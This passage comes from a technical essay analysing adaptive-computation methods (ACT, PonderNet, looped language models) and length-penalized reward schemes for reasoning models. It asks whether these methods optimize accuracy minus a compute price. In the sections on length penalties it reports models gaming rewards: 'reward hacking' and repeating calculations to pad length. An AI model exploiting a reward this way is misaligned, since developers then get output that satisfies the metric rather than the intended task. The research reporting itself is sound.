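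Figurnov and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2016 paper, using ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. The steps in their network are its layers. For each price, they trained a fixed-depth network that used about the same amount of computation.

| Price τ | Accuracy, adaptive depth | Accuracy, fixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.11% | 73.03% |
| 0.005 | 73.95% | 74.34% |
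| 0.001 | 75.05% | 75.69% |
| 0.0005 | 75.37% | 75.88% |

The fixed networks did slightly better at three of the four compute prices. The differences are small, and they are in accuracy on new images rather than in the training loss, but there is no sign of an advantage from adapting. The method was more useful when it could stop separately at each position in an image. In an object-detection test, that version scored 29.04 with 72 percent of the full network's computation, compared with 29.24 for the full network.

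Figurnov and colleagues also ran into a version of the one-step problem. Each layer in an image network has its own parameters, and layers that the network skips get too little training to become useful. Skipping them then saves more in ponder cost than they could contribute, so the network keeps skipping them. They avoided this by starting with a network already trained at full depth and initializing the halting unit to stop late. The number of steps a network learns to take therefore depends on how it is initialized as well as on the compute price.

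Some comparisons are more favorable to adaptive computation time. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) compares it with a baseline that always takes three steps, the highest average among the adaptive networks, and reports that adapting either improved accuracy or matched the baseline's with fewer steps.

### Inputs harder than those in training

The method's most impressive result since then concerns inputs harder than any in training. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) combined it with recurrent image networks in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*. In one task, the network must determine whether two dots lie on the same winding path. It was trained on paths of 9, 14 and 18 segments and tested on paths of 21 and 24. In the other, it must mark the route through a maze, and an answer counts only if every pixel is correct. Training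 used grids of 9×9 and 15×15, and testing used 19×19 and 25×25.

Their best network was right on 92.9 percent of the 21-segment paths and 85.8 percent of the 24-segment paths, where guessing gives 50. It solved 86.8 percent of the 19×19 mazes and 50.0 percent of the 25×25 mazes. It also took longer on the harder inputs. Paths of 9 segments typically took four to six steps, and paths of 24 took up to nine. A different recurrent network, which stopped when its internal state had nearly stopped changing, did no better than guessing on the longer paths. (On parity, PonderNet's designers had found adaptive computation time much worse at extrapolating than their own method.)

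The loss in this experiment does not penalize the number of steps, N. Veerabadran and colleagues subtract τ times the sum of the halting scores before the last step, which equals 1 − R, so their formula penalizes only R. Graves's training treats N as constant anyway, so both formulas give the same gradient for the same run. The networks still learned to spend more steps on longer paths, even though the loss as written could penalize two steps as much as nine. They seem to have learned something more like a rule for recognizing when the path has been traced than a calculation of the penalty for each step.

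### Looped language models

Interest in adaptive computation time has revived with looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times. Wu, Heo and Tan trained such models with a maximum of eight iterations for *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026). In one experiment, they varied the compute price in Graves's method from 0.0001 to 1.

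At compute prices up to 0.003, almost every token ran all eight iterations. At 0.01 and 0.03, the number of iterations varied between tokens and averaged about 7.4 under the strictest stopping threshold. At 0.1 and above, the average was below two, and relaxing the threshold to 95 percent stopped every token after one iteration. Wu and colleagues conclude that the price selects how many iterations the model runs rather than a policy for deciding when to stop.

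The gap in the middle is hard to reconcile with optimization. In Wu and colleagues' smallest models, three iterations were only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than eight, while one iteration was about 0.05 worse. (Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text.) Going from one iteration to three lowers this figure by about 0.015 per added iteration, and going from three to eight lowers it by about 0.004. Three iterations should therefore beat both one and eight over a nearly fourfold range of prices. Neighboring prices in the upper part of the sweep were only about threefold apart, yet none produced an average near three iterations under the strictest threshold. The evidence is thin, since only one model was trained at each of the four highest prices.

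They also found a milder version of Graves's loophole. They trained other models whose halting units produce stopping probabilities, with a penalty that favors early stopping. As in Graves's method, the task loss applied to a weighted average over iterations. The probabilities implied an average of fewer than four iterations. But when each token ran until its accumulated stopping probability reached 90 percent, the average was between 7.6 and 7.9, because many tokens had a high probability of stopping early but more than a 10 percent probability of reaching the eighth iteration. Training never scored the output of a single iteration on its own, and using only the last one made predictions about 0.2 bits per byte worse, which is most of the difference between their smallest and largest models (140 million and 1.3 billion parameters).

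Even a well-calibrated price per token can fail to reflect the actual computing time. Servers usually generate many texts at once, and each round lasts until the slowest token stops. In one of the models that did stop early, tokens averaged 2.8 iterations, but rounds with 32 texts averaged 4.4.

Some developers avoid the problem by not training a halting rule. *LT2* (2026), a paper on faster looped models, describes adaptive computation time in an appendix but uses a fixed number of loops for pre-training. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained models without a halting unit to give usable answers after every loop. They then added a simple stopping rule, such as stopping when the model's confidence in its top answer passes a threshold. On modular arithmetic problems, these rules often matched or beat learned halting units at the same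 average number of loops. In two larger released models, the learned units were competitive with such rules but not always better.

In the recent methods they study, Popescu and colleagues trace the weakness to using the same halting probabilities both to determine when the model stops and to weight each loop's answer in the training loss. A halting unit that favors late stopping therefore leaves the early answers poorly trained, which makes stopping early a bad choice.

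Such a confidence threshold comes close to satisficing in Simon's sense. Popescu and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on separate validation examples and compared accuracy with the average number of loops. Choosing a threshold from this comparison sets how much extra accuracy justifies more loops, but the training loss included no penalty for computation.

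## PonderNet: a prior on stopping times that contains a price

Adaptive computation time had two faults that its successors tried to repair. Its gradient contained no information about steps the network had not run, and its results depended heavily on the compute price τ, which Graves had to set by hand. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) changed both the stopping rule and the penalty. It penalizes the network for departing from a chosen distribution of stopping times, rather than for each step. This penalty still contains a compute price, along with a bonus that works against it, although it looks like a counterexample to the second premise, that all these methods optimize a priced objective.

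### The loss

At each step n, the network produces an answer and a halting probability λₙ, which is the probability of stopping at that step if it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is therefore

p(n) = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

For example, halting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 give a 20 percent chance of stopping at step one and 40 percent each for steps two and three. When the trained network runs, it makes a random draw at each step to determine whether it stops, and it gives the answer from the step where it stops. During training it runs for up to N steps regardless, and the loss is

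total loss = Σ p(n) L(n) + β × KL(p ‖ prior).

Here L(n) is the task loss of the answer at step n, so the first term is the expected task loss. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The prior is the distribution of stopping times for a process that stops with the same probability λp at every step, so its mean is 1/λp steps. The developer chooses both λp and the weight β.

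The first term scores each answer separately, so the network can't gain by enlarging its late outputs, as it could in Graves's method. It also gives a better gradient. The gradient of the expected task loss with respect to λₙ is the probability of reaching step n, multiplied by the difference between L(n) and the expected loss from continuing. An optimal searcher would make the same comparison if computation had no penalty.

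### The price inside the prior

Banino and colleagues write that they do not regularize the network to "explicitly minimize the number of computing steps". They say the penalty encourages exploration, and that pressure to compute efficiently arises naturally as a form of Occam's razor.

Their paper does not write the divergence out term by term, but doing so takes only a few lines. By definition, KL(p ‖ prior) is the sum over n of p(n) × [ln p(n) − ln prior(n)]. The first part of the sum is −H(p), where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the stopping times are. For the second part, the prior gives step n a probability of λp(1 − λp)ⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is ln λp + (n − 1) ln(1 − λp). Averaging this over the stopping times gives

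KL = −H(p) − ln λp − (E[n] − 1) ln(1 − λp),

where E[n] is the expected number of steps. The middle term is a constant. Since ln(1 − λp) is negative, the last term grows in a straight line with the expected number of steps. After multiplication by β, the loss therefore contains a price of −β ln(1 − λp) per step and a bonus of β for each unit of entropy.

| λp | Mean of the prior, in steps | Price per step at β = 0.01 |
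|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.023 |

In practice, the prior has to end at the maximum number of steps N. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 only adds another constant to the loss, so the price stays the same. The mean of the prior falls, however, from 10 steps to about 7.2 when λp = 0.1 and N = 20.

So the statement that PonderNet does not explicitly minimize steps accurately describes how its designers arrived at the loss, but the loss does penalize steps. Banino and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in their appendix, where they list an incentive "to not ponder for longer than the prior" among the prior's benefits. They also point out that the divergence has the same units as cross-entropy, the usual task loss for classification. Graves wanted error and computation in common units so that the weight of the penalty would no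 longer be arbitrary. But common units would settle that weight only if β were 1, and Banino and colleagues used 0.01.

The entropy bonus greatly changes the effect of the price. Suppose extra steps had no effect on the task loss. With only the price in the loss, the best policy would be to stop after one step. With the full divergence, the best policy is to copy the prior, which for λp = 0.1 means an average of ten steps (or 7.2 with the limit of 20). Stopping earlier would lower the price but reduce the bonus by more. The penalty therefore pushes the network's average number of steps toward the prior's, even when that means taking more steps.

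### The optimum is a lottery

For one input with fixed losses L(n), the stopping distribution that minimizes PonderNet's loss has a simple form:

p(n) is proportional to prior(n) × exp(−L(n)/β).

Suppose λp = 0.5, β = 0.01 and the maximum is three steps, with task losses of 0.69, 0.05 and 0.04. The first answer is a guess between two options, the second is nearly right and the third is slightly better. The formula gives almost no probability to stopping at step one, 42 percent to step two and 58 percent to step three. The prior makes step two twice as likely as step three, while the exponential makes it e times less likely. A searcher facing only the price would always take the third step, because it reduces the task loss by 0.01 and has a price of 0.007.

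The odds of continuing are exp(net gain/β), where the net gain is the improvement in task loss minus the price. In the example this is exp(0.0031/0.01), or about 1.4 to 1. If the net gain were 0.05, the odds would be about 150 to 1. The optimum is close to ordinary maximization when one stopping point is clearly better than the others, and close to random choice when they are nearly equal. Economists use a similar formula, the logit rule, to describe people who usually but not always choose the better option.

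Whether the lottery counts as maximizing depends on the quantity measured. It exactly minimizes the full loss, which includes the entropy bonus. Measured by task loss plus the price alone, it does worse than the best step by 0.0031 on 42 percent of occasions, and further training would not remove this inefficiency, because the objective rewards it. The lottery also has no standard for "good enough", unlike a satisficer, which might have stopped at step two if its standard were a loss below 0.1. Only the differences between losses affect the lottery, so adding 1 to all three would leave its probabilities unchanged, whereas the satisficer would no longer find any of the answers good enough. Doubling every loss would raise the lottery's probability of choosing step three to 79 percent. The softened optimum is therefore much closer to maximization than to satisficing, though it doesn't fit the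 second premise, because it maximizes more than accuracy minus the compute price.

The formula treats the losses as fixed, but training changes them along with the halting probabilities. As in the looped models discussed earlier, these probabilities also determine how much training each answer gets, so training can settle on a stopping point that is best only because the network never learned to use the others.

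### PonderNet's experiments

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on Graves's parity task, where it was more accurate than adaptive computation time and used fewer steps. It was also less sensitive to its settings. PonderNet solved the task at every one of the ten values of λp they tried except 0.9, whereas adaptive computation time succeeded at only a few of the values of τ.

With λp = 0.1, the network settled at about three steps, although the prior had a mean of ten. Banino and colleagues present this as the network overcoming a wasteful prior. The compute price contained in the divergence does not explain the reduction, because the divergence as a whole pulls toward the prior. The pressure must have come from the task loss or from the way training proceeded. Even weak pressure could have been enough. At β = 0.01, if the loss rose by only 0.003 with each step, the optimum would shift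 from a mean of ten steps to a mean of three (ignoring the limit of 20).

When PonderNet failed at λp = 0.9, training had probably also missed a much better solution. About three steps were enough in the other run, and always stopping at step three would add only about 0.05 to the loss, while guessing gives a task loss of 0.69. Adaptive computation time failed in a similar way on this task at a time penalty of 0.1. The weighting could explain PonderNet's failure, because a network that follows the prior stops at step three less than 1 percent of the time, so the third answer gets hardly any training.

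In a harder version, Banino and colleagues used lists of 96 elements, training on lists with 1 to 48 nonzero elements and testing on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and took about five steps, nearly twice as many as on the original task. Adaptive computation time did no better than chance. An optimal searcher might take more steps on the harder task, but so might a network that recognized when it had finished counting. The experiment did not vary the compute price or the stakes.

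The remaining tests mainly measure performance. On bAbI, which has 20 kinds of question about short stories, a PonderNet version of the Universal Transformer (a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly) needed 1,658 steps to solve all 20. The original, which used adaptive computation time, needed 10,161. PonderNet's average error was 0.15 percent and the original's was 0.29 percent, with overlapping margins. Banino and colleagues took the Universal Transformer's results from earlier papers and searched over λp for their own, so the sixfold reduction in steps is between two tuned systems whose penalties were not matched in strength. On a task that requires linking two images through a third, PonderNet reached 97.9 percent accuracy and the Universal Transformer 85.6 percent.

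### Learned exits without a price

Several recent looped language models learn an exit with some version of PonderNet's loss. The largest is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained on 7.7 trillion tokens in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). They replaced the geometric prior with a uniform one, which gives every exit the same probability. The logarithm of a uniform prior is the same at every step, so the divergence reduces to minus the entropy plus a constant. The loss therefore keeps the entropy bonus but no longer includes a price for each extra step.

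Zhu and colleagues did this deliberately. They write that a geometric prior softly favors earlier halting, and that they wanted exits to depend on the difficulty of the input rather than on "any global compute preference", which supports the decomposition above. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of training recipes for looped models, writes out the same identity for the uniform prior, and *CHASE* (2026) applies Ouro's objective to a looped state-space model, an alternative to the transformer. These systems are exceptions to the second premise, at least in this stage of training, because they learn stopping probabilities from a loss that does not penalize computation.

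Zhu and colleagues explain that without the entropy bonus, the model learns to always run to the last loop. Later loops usually give slightly better predictions, so training shifts probability toward them. Those loops then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts still more probability toward them.

Ouro adds a price in a second training stage, which freezes the language model and trains only the exit gate, the small layer that produces the halting probabilities. The gate learns to favor continuing if the last loop reduced the loss by more than 0.005, and to favor stopping if it reduced the loss by less. This resembles the economist's rule of searching until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, with 0.005 as the cost. But Ouro's rule uses the benefit of the loop just completed instead of the next one. If a problem needs two loops of preparation before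 the answer improves, the rule favors stopping just before the gain.

The gate's training target is also soft. For an improvement I, the target probability of continuing is 1/(1 + exp(−50 × (I − 0.005))). An improvement of 0.1 gives 0.99. Zhu and colleagues count any negative improvement as zero, so the target never falls below 0.44. The model stops when its accumulated exit probability reaches a threshold q, which the developer can change after training to adjust how much computation the model uses.

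*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) recounts Ouro's own comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The trained gate scored highest at every level of computation, but a rule that halted once the model's internal state had nearly stopped changing came within one or two percentage points. The practical saving may be small. Wu and colleagues found that at a threshold that preserved the quality of the larger Ouro model's predictions, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops. A batch of 32 tokens skipped only about 1 percent, because it runs until its slowest token stops.

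### A case where the price predicts the stopping times

Wu and colleagues also trained models with PonderNet's original kind of loss, which scores every iteration separately. Their prior had λp = 0.25 and a maximum of eight iterations, with a mean of about three. At β = 0.01, the expected number of iterations rose well above three during training. Tokens ran for more than six iterations even under a rule that stopped each token once its cumulative stopping probability reached 5 percent. At β = 0.1, the expected number was between 4.0 and 4.3, depending on model size.

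The decomposition predicts this fairly well. The price per iteration is about 0.003 at the lower β and 0.029 at the higher one. In the smallest models, as mentioned earlier, each added iteration gains 0.015 bits per byte up to three iterations and 0.004 after that. If a token is about 4.5 bytes of text, these gains are roughly 0.047 and 0.012 in the units of the training loss. The lower price is below both gains, so all eight iterations are worthwhile, while the higher price is between them, so three is best. With the entropy bonus included, the formula for the optimum gives averages of about 7.4 iterations at the lower β and 4.1 at the higher one.

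This calculation is rough because it assumes a typical token length, covers only two values of β, and assigns every token the average loss curve, which comes from models trained separately at each depth. Still, it is better evidence for the second premise than most of the results for adaptive computation time, where intermediate prices often failed to produce intermediate stopping times.

Wu and colleagues emphasize that β, besides penalizing further iterations, affects the quality of early answers. With the weak prior, the early iterations received so little weight that their answers were poor. A model forced to stop after one iteration was about 0.3 bits per byte worse than a model with no halting unit. With the strong prior, it was about 0.06 bits per byte better.

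To test whether the model gave more iterations to the tokens that needed them, Wu and colleagues kept the same iteration counts but assigned them to tokens at random. In the smallest model, this removed about two-fifths of its lead over the model without a halting unit. The rest of the lead came from being good at every depth, but part of that advantage was due to a weak comparison, because the model without a halting unit had seldom trained at three iterations or fewer. After they retrained that model at shallower depths, the lead shrank to about a third of its original size, and most of what remained came from matching iterations to tokens.

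### When stopping collapses

Learned exits often end up barely adaptive. *LT2* uses a fixed number of loops partly because small changes to the weight of the ponder cost can switch a model between always stopping after one iteration and never stopping early. *AdaPonderLM* (2026), which attaches gates to individual tokens, describes the same two outcomes when a single small network predicts the stops. Its full method, which includes a mechanism for selecting which tokens to stop, avoided both outcomes and saved about 10 percent of the steps in a five-step model, while the loss rose from 2.725 to 2.729. But a model that always took four steps saved 20 percent, with a loss of 2.728.

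Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on binary addition in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. They trained looped transformers on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. They counted an answer as correct if it was right at any point within a limit of slightly more loops than digits, so the scores measure what the models could compute, not whether they stopped at the right time.

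| Training method | Accuracy on longer numbers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 loops | 34.2% | 7.4 |
| PonderNet-style loss | 29.4% | 15.1 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0% | 2.7 |

The PonderNet-style models often collapsed to a nearly fixed stopping time, even though training included an entropy bonus. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the weighting causes this. Early in training, a few examples make some stopping time slightly more likely, so it gets more of the training and becomes even more likely.

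RL-Halting, their alternative, samples one stopping time for each example, trains the answer only at that time, and rewards the halting unit with the negative task loss plus an entropy bonus. But averaged over the random samples, this method also gives more training to the more likely stopping times, so the feedback explanation is incomplete. The difference may come from sampling noise, or from the reward changing only the halting unit and not the rest of the network. Kuo and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. RL-Halting was also not always better. On a sequence-copying task, it scored 43.2 percent, below all three of the hand-designed schedules they tried.

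RL-Halting is a particularly clear exception to the second premise, because no stage of its training penalizes computation. Kuo and colleagues say they did not design it to save computation, yet it learned to stop later on longer numbers. Taking more steps on harder inputs often makes a network look as if it were weighing accuracy against computation, but RL-Halting shows that this behavior can arise without a compute penalty. Without the entropy bonus, however, the stopping times became almost fixed at a small number of loops and accuracy fell to 12.5 percent.

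Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, report the most complete collapse to early stopping. They added a loop to a frozen pretrained language model and tested it on multiple-choice math problems. Accuracy was 50.0 percent with one loop, 54.7 with two and 53.6 with eight. Halting units trained with adaptive computation time's penalty or PonderNet's prior stopped after one loop on average at all three penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1. They conclude that because few examples benefit from more loops, a general pressure to stop early outweighs the evidence that some do. They limit this conclusion to halting units attached to a frozen model and say it does not refute either method as originally designed.

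Wang and colleagues' own halting unit learns from a direct measurement of whether any deeper loop would lower the loss by more than a set margin, with no further penalty on computation. Unlike Ouro's gate, it is trained to look ahead. It reached 56.9 percent with an average of 2.04 loops, but they required it to run at least two. Without that minimum, it too mostly stopped after one, so the penalties can't be the only cause of the collapse. With the same minimum, the penalized units never went beyond two loops, while the unpenalized one went deeper on 2.7 percent of the problems, which accounted for its entire advantage over always running two.

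## Length-penalized reasoning models: a price that varies by question

Reasoning models write one token after another until they produce a special token that ends the text. They have no halting unit, and every word choice can affect when they stop. For example, a model usually writes more after "Wait" or "Alternatively" and less once it starts to state a final answer. Any compute price has to come from the reward.

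The second premise fits the simplest length penalties, which subtract a fixed amount of reward for every token. But many developers use penalties that subtract less per token on some questions than on others, or that set a target length or a cap. Even with a fixed penalty per token, training often ends far from the highest reward available.

### How rewards change the length of answers

During reinforcement learning, the model usually writes a group of 8 or 16 answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is roughly its reward minus the group's average. It then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

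If the wrong answers in a group happen to be longer than the right ones, training shortens the model's answers even though the reward doesn't depend on length. If all the answers are right, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. A length penalty gives shorter right answers a higher reward than longer ones, so the model still learns from questions it always gets right, but only from differences in length.

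### Grading answers against each other

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a reward that penalizes only right answers:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / spread) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

The mean and the spread (standard deviation) are those of the lengths of the right answers to the same question. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 for an answer of average length. The developer sets α, which must be below 1 so that a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

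The reward depends on how long an answer is compared with the model's other correct answers to the same question, so the penalty per token differs between questions. The table shows how much reward an answer loses, at α = 0.2, when its length goes from one spread below the mean to one spread above it.

| Right answers to the question | Change in length | Reward lost | Loss per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
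| Mean 2,000, spread 500 | 1,500 to 2,500 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Mean 10,000, spread 2,500 | 7,500 to 12,500 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| Mean 1,000, spread 250 | 750 to 1,250 | 0.092 | 0.185 |

The penalty per token is one fifth as large for the question with long answers as for the question in the first row. Arora and Zanette intended this, because they did not want to penalize long reasoning on hard questions disproportionately. The last row could represent the first question after training has halved the length of its answers. The penalty per token would then have doubled, even though α is unchanged.

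If all the right answers to a question became half as long, the mean and spread of their lengths would also halve, so each answer would have the same penalty as before and the average reward would not change. A right answer can get a higher reward only by being shorter than the model's other right answers. Training still shortens the answers, because each update treats the current mean and spread as fixed and the next update measures them again. Taken literally, the formula is not accuracy minus a penalty on tokens, and training with it does not move toward the maximum of such a quantity.

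In practice, α nevertheless works much like a price. Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps on 3,200 math problems. Its answers became about 50 percent shorter on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, its answers became 30 percent shorter and accuracy fell by 1 percent. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition, one model's answers were 16 percent shorter and slightly more accurate, while the model trained at α = 0.2 gave answers about 30 percent shorter and lost 2 percent in accuracy. Models trained at higher values of α generally wrote shorter and less accurate answers.

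Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tried their own version of this reward and found that total reward rose while training accuracy initially fell, which they call reward hacking. But shortening all answers uniformly doesn't raise the reward under relative grading, so something else must have caused the increase. The model may have produced fewer answers in an invalid format, which their scoring penalized more heavily than wrong answers.

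### Hopeless questions

When a question is too hard for the model, a length penalty on right answers alone has very different effects from one on all answers. Suppose that writing 10,000 tokens gives a 2 percent chance of a right answer, and that giving up after 100 tokens gives none. With an additive penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens on all answers, the expected reward is 0.02 − 0.50 = −0.48 for the long attempt and −0.005 for giving up, so the model should give up.

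Under Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.2, a right answer earns at least 0.8. The long attempt therefore has an expected reward of at least 0.016, compared with zero for giving up, so the model should make the attempt. The chance of being right multiplies the whole penalty, so extra tokens barely reduce the expected reward when that chance is close to zero.

The optimal searcher discussed earlier made fewer observations on the harder question because each one was worth so little. A model that perfectly maximized a reward like Arora and Zanette's would have no such reason to stop. Training does not directly teach a model to persist either, because all the rewards are zero when every answer in a group is wrong. The length of its answers to questions it cannot answer correctly therefore depends on what the model learned elsewhere.

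### Prices, targets and caps

Additive length penalties are the clearest examples of maximizing under a compute price. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one that subtracts 0.3 × length/8,192 from the reward, whether or not the answer is right. This penalty deducts about 0.037 per 1,000 tokens on every question.

A variant called ALP multiplies the price by the model's current success rate on the question. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its formula as

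reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × length × success rate,

where the success rate counts as at least 1/G for a group of G answers. With groups of 16, tokens are up to 16 times as expensive on a question the model always solves as on one it never solves. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so there is still a weak reason to give up on a hopeless question. As the model gets better at a question, the price rises.

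Some rewards compare each answer with the most extreme ones in its group. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the reward used for the model Kimi k1.5, which adds 0.5 to a right answer if it is the shortest in the group and subtracts 0.5 if it is the longest. Another method, ShorterBetter, targets the length of the shortest right answer. If the model answers a question correctly in 900, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the target is 900, even if the 900-token answer was a lucky guess and most answers of that length would be wrong. This target is more like Simon's aspiration level, which adjusts to the offers received so far, than like a threshold calculated from costs and benefits.

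LASER, a method from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, gives a right answer a bonus of 0.5 if it is no longer than a target length. Making the answer shorter than that earns nothing more. This is satisficing about length, since the reward contains a standard for "short enough". A later version sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and adjusts them during training. With this version and a close variant, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 6.1 percentage points on AIME 2024 while using 63 percent fewer tokens.

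The simplest method is truncation, which cuts off any answer that exceeds a fixed length and treats it as wrong. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a limit of 4,000 tokens. As explained earlier, a limit on average computation is nearly equivalent to a price, but a standard that every case has to meet, like this one, generally is not. Answers within the limit incur no length penalty, so the implied price is zero on a question that takes 1,500 tokens and prohibitive on one that takes 6,000.

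### Several problems in one window

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed length from the reward. During training, their model solved three problems one after another in a single text of at most 5,120 tokens. The reward depended only on the share of right answers and on their format. A long solution to the first problem could leave no tokens for the last.

This constraint is closer to a price than truncation is. Tokens used on one problem could have improved accuracy on the others. An ideal model would divide its tokens so that the last few used on each problem added the same amount of accuracy, as it would if tokens had the same price on every problem. It would also leave a hopeless problem quickly, unless no other problems remained. The implied price still differs between texts, because tokens are scarcer when a text contains three hard problems than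 when it contains three easy ones.

Yang and colleagues then gave the trained models one problem at a time, with room for 32,768 tokens. Their smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, used 40 to 63 percent fewer tokens than before on five math tests. Its accuracy rose on three of them but fell from 40.0 to 33.3 percent on AIME 2025 (a drop of two questions out of 30) and from 91.4 to 87.6 percent on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems. A model with 4 billion parameters used 16 to 32 percent fewer tokens and improved on all five tests. Both models therefore kept writing briefly when problems no longer had to share space, even where the smaller one might have benefited from writing more.

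Putting several questions in one context window shortened answers even without this training. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model used 8,482 tokens per AIME 2025 question when given one at a time and 2,458 when given five together.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Effect of length on reward | Type | Reason to give up on a hopeless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty | Every token costs the same | Price | Yes |
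| ALP | Tokens cost more on questions the model often solves | Price that varies by question | Weak |
| Arora and Zanette | Right answers compete with each other | Relative price | None |
| ShorterBetter | Shortest right answer sets the goal | Moving target | Varies |
| LASER | Bonus for right answers below a set length | Target | None |
| DLER | No reward beyond 4,000 tokens | Limit on each answer | None |
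| Batched Contextual Reinforcement | Three problems share 5,120 tokens | Limit on a total | Yes, unless it comes last |

### How close training comes to the best reward

An additive price lets us check whether training increases the reward it is supposed to maximize. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with their price and measured its accuracy and length on MATH-500 during training. The last column is accuracy minus that price. The bottom row applies the same price to a model trained with a different reward, described below.

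| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| After 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| After 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |
| Trained with a different reward | 88.4% | 2,134 | 0.81 |

For the first 400 steps, training improved the trade-off. Then the answers became so short that the model scored worse than before training, even counting the tokens saved. The bottom row shows that a model of the same size could do much better at this price. The calculation is approximate because the test problems differ from the training problems and the token counts include the final answer as well as the reasoning. But the decline is too large to dismiss easily and hard to reconcile with the idea that the trained model maximizes its priced objective.

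Lee and colleagues' explanation concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the spread is large and a small length penalty stays small. When all the answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by this tiny spread makes the difference between 2,000 and 2,010 tokens count as much as the difference between right and wrong normally does. Lee and colleagues write that the advantage can grow without limit, but by their own formula its size is always 1 in a group of two. The problem is that the advantage does not shrink when the length differences become trivial.

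Arora and Zanette had found the same problem in groups where every answer is right. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer has a normalized advantage of √3 whatever α is. At α = 0.2, length has about eight times as much influence in such a group as in one where half the answers are right. The algorithm therefore changes the trade-off the developer set between accuracy and tokens. Arora and Zanette stopped dividing by the standard deviation because it made accuracy fall sharply during training.

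Lee and colleagues found that limiting the penalty to right answers helped but didn't guarantee stable training. Two models trained with the same reward but different random seeds finished far apart, one with 84.4 percent accuracy and 2,255 tokens, the other with 59.6 percent and 591 tokens. By the same kind of estimate as before, the average reward rose from about 0.97 to 1.03 in the first run and fell to 0.76 in the second.

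Their solution, which produced the bottom row of the table, adjusts the weight of the length bonus during training. It raises the weight by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds up, and lowers it by 5 percent at a time when accuracy drops by more than a set tolerance. The weight acts as the price, and it resembles the Lagrange multiplier described earlier, which takes whatever value is needed to meet a limit. Here the limit is on how far accuracy may drop.

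Yang and colleagues saw a more complete collapse when they added an explicit length penalty to their shared-window training. In one run, accuracy had a weight of 5 and length a weight of 1, so getting one of the three problems right was worth 1.67, more than the largest possible length penalty. The model still learned to write almost nothing, and its accuracy fell to zero. A run from the same starting model without the length penalty improved throughout, so the model could probably have learned a better policy.

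Some collapses in answer length may be closer to the optimum than they look. He, Zhou and colleagues (*To Think or Not to Think*, 2026) subtracted length/6,144 from the reward, a penalty per token more than four times as high as Lee and colleagues'. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 86 percent of MATH-500 problems with an average of 5,246 tokens, which would earn almost no net reward under this penalty. A model that guessed after 100 tokens and was right only 20 percent of the time would earn more. The collapse in this model's answer length during training may therefore have fit the reward fairly closely.

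With the same reward, the larger Qwen3-4B's answers became shorter at first and then longer again, because wrong answers grew while right ones kept shrinking. A wrong answer of 6,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.98 and one of 100 tokens gets −0.02, so this growth lowered the reward with no compensating benefit. Qwen3-8B was more stable, and its answers lengthened only modestly late in training.

He and colleagues also tried adding length/6,144 instead of subtracting it. Outputs soon approached the cap, and in the smallest and largest models the share that contained a final answer fell to about 35 to 40 percent. The models increasingly repeated themselves, for instance by rechecking the same calculation. Repetition is an easy way to earn a reward for length, much like the loophole Graves found in his penalty on expected steps. But the models' behavior didn't maximize the reward, because an unfinished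 output that fills the cap earns 1, while a right answer of 3,000 tokens earns about 1.49 and one that just fits earns nearly 2.

### Accuracy that peaks at an intermediate length

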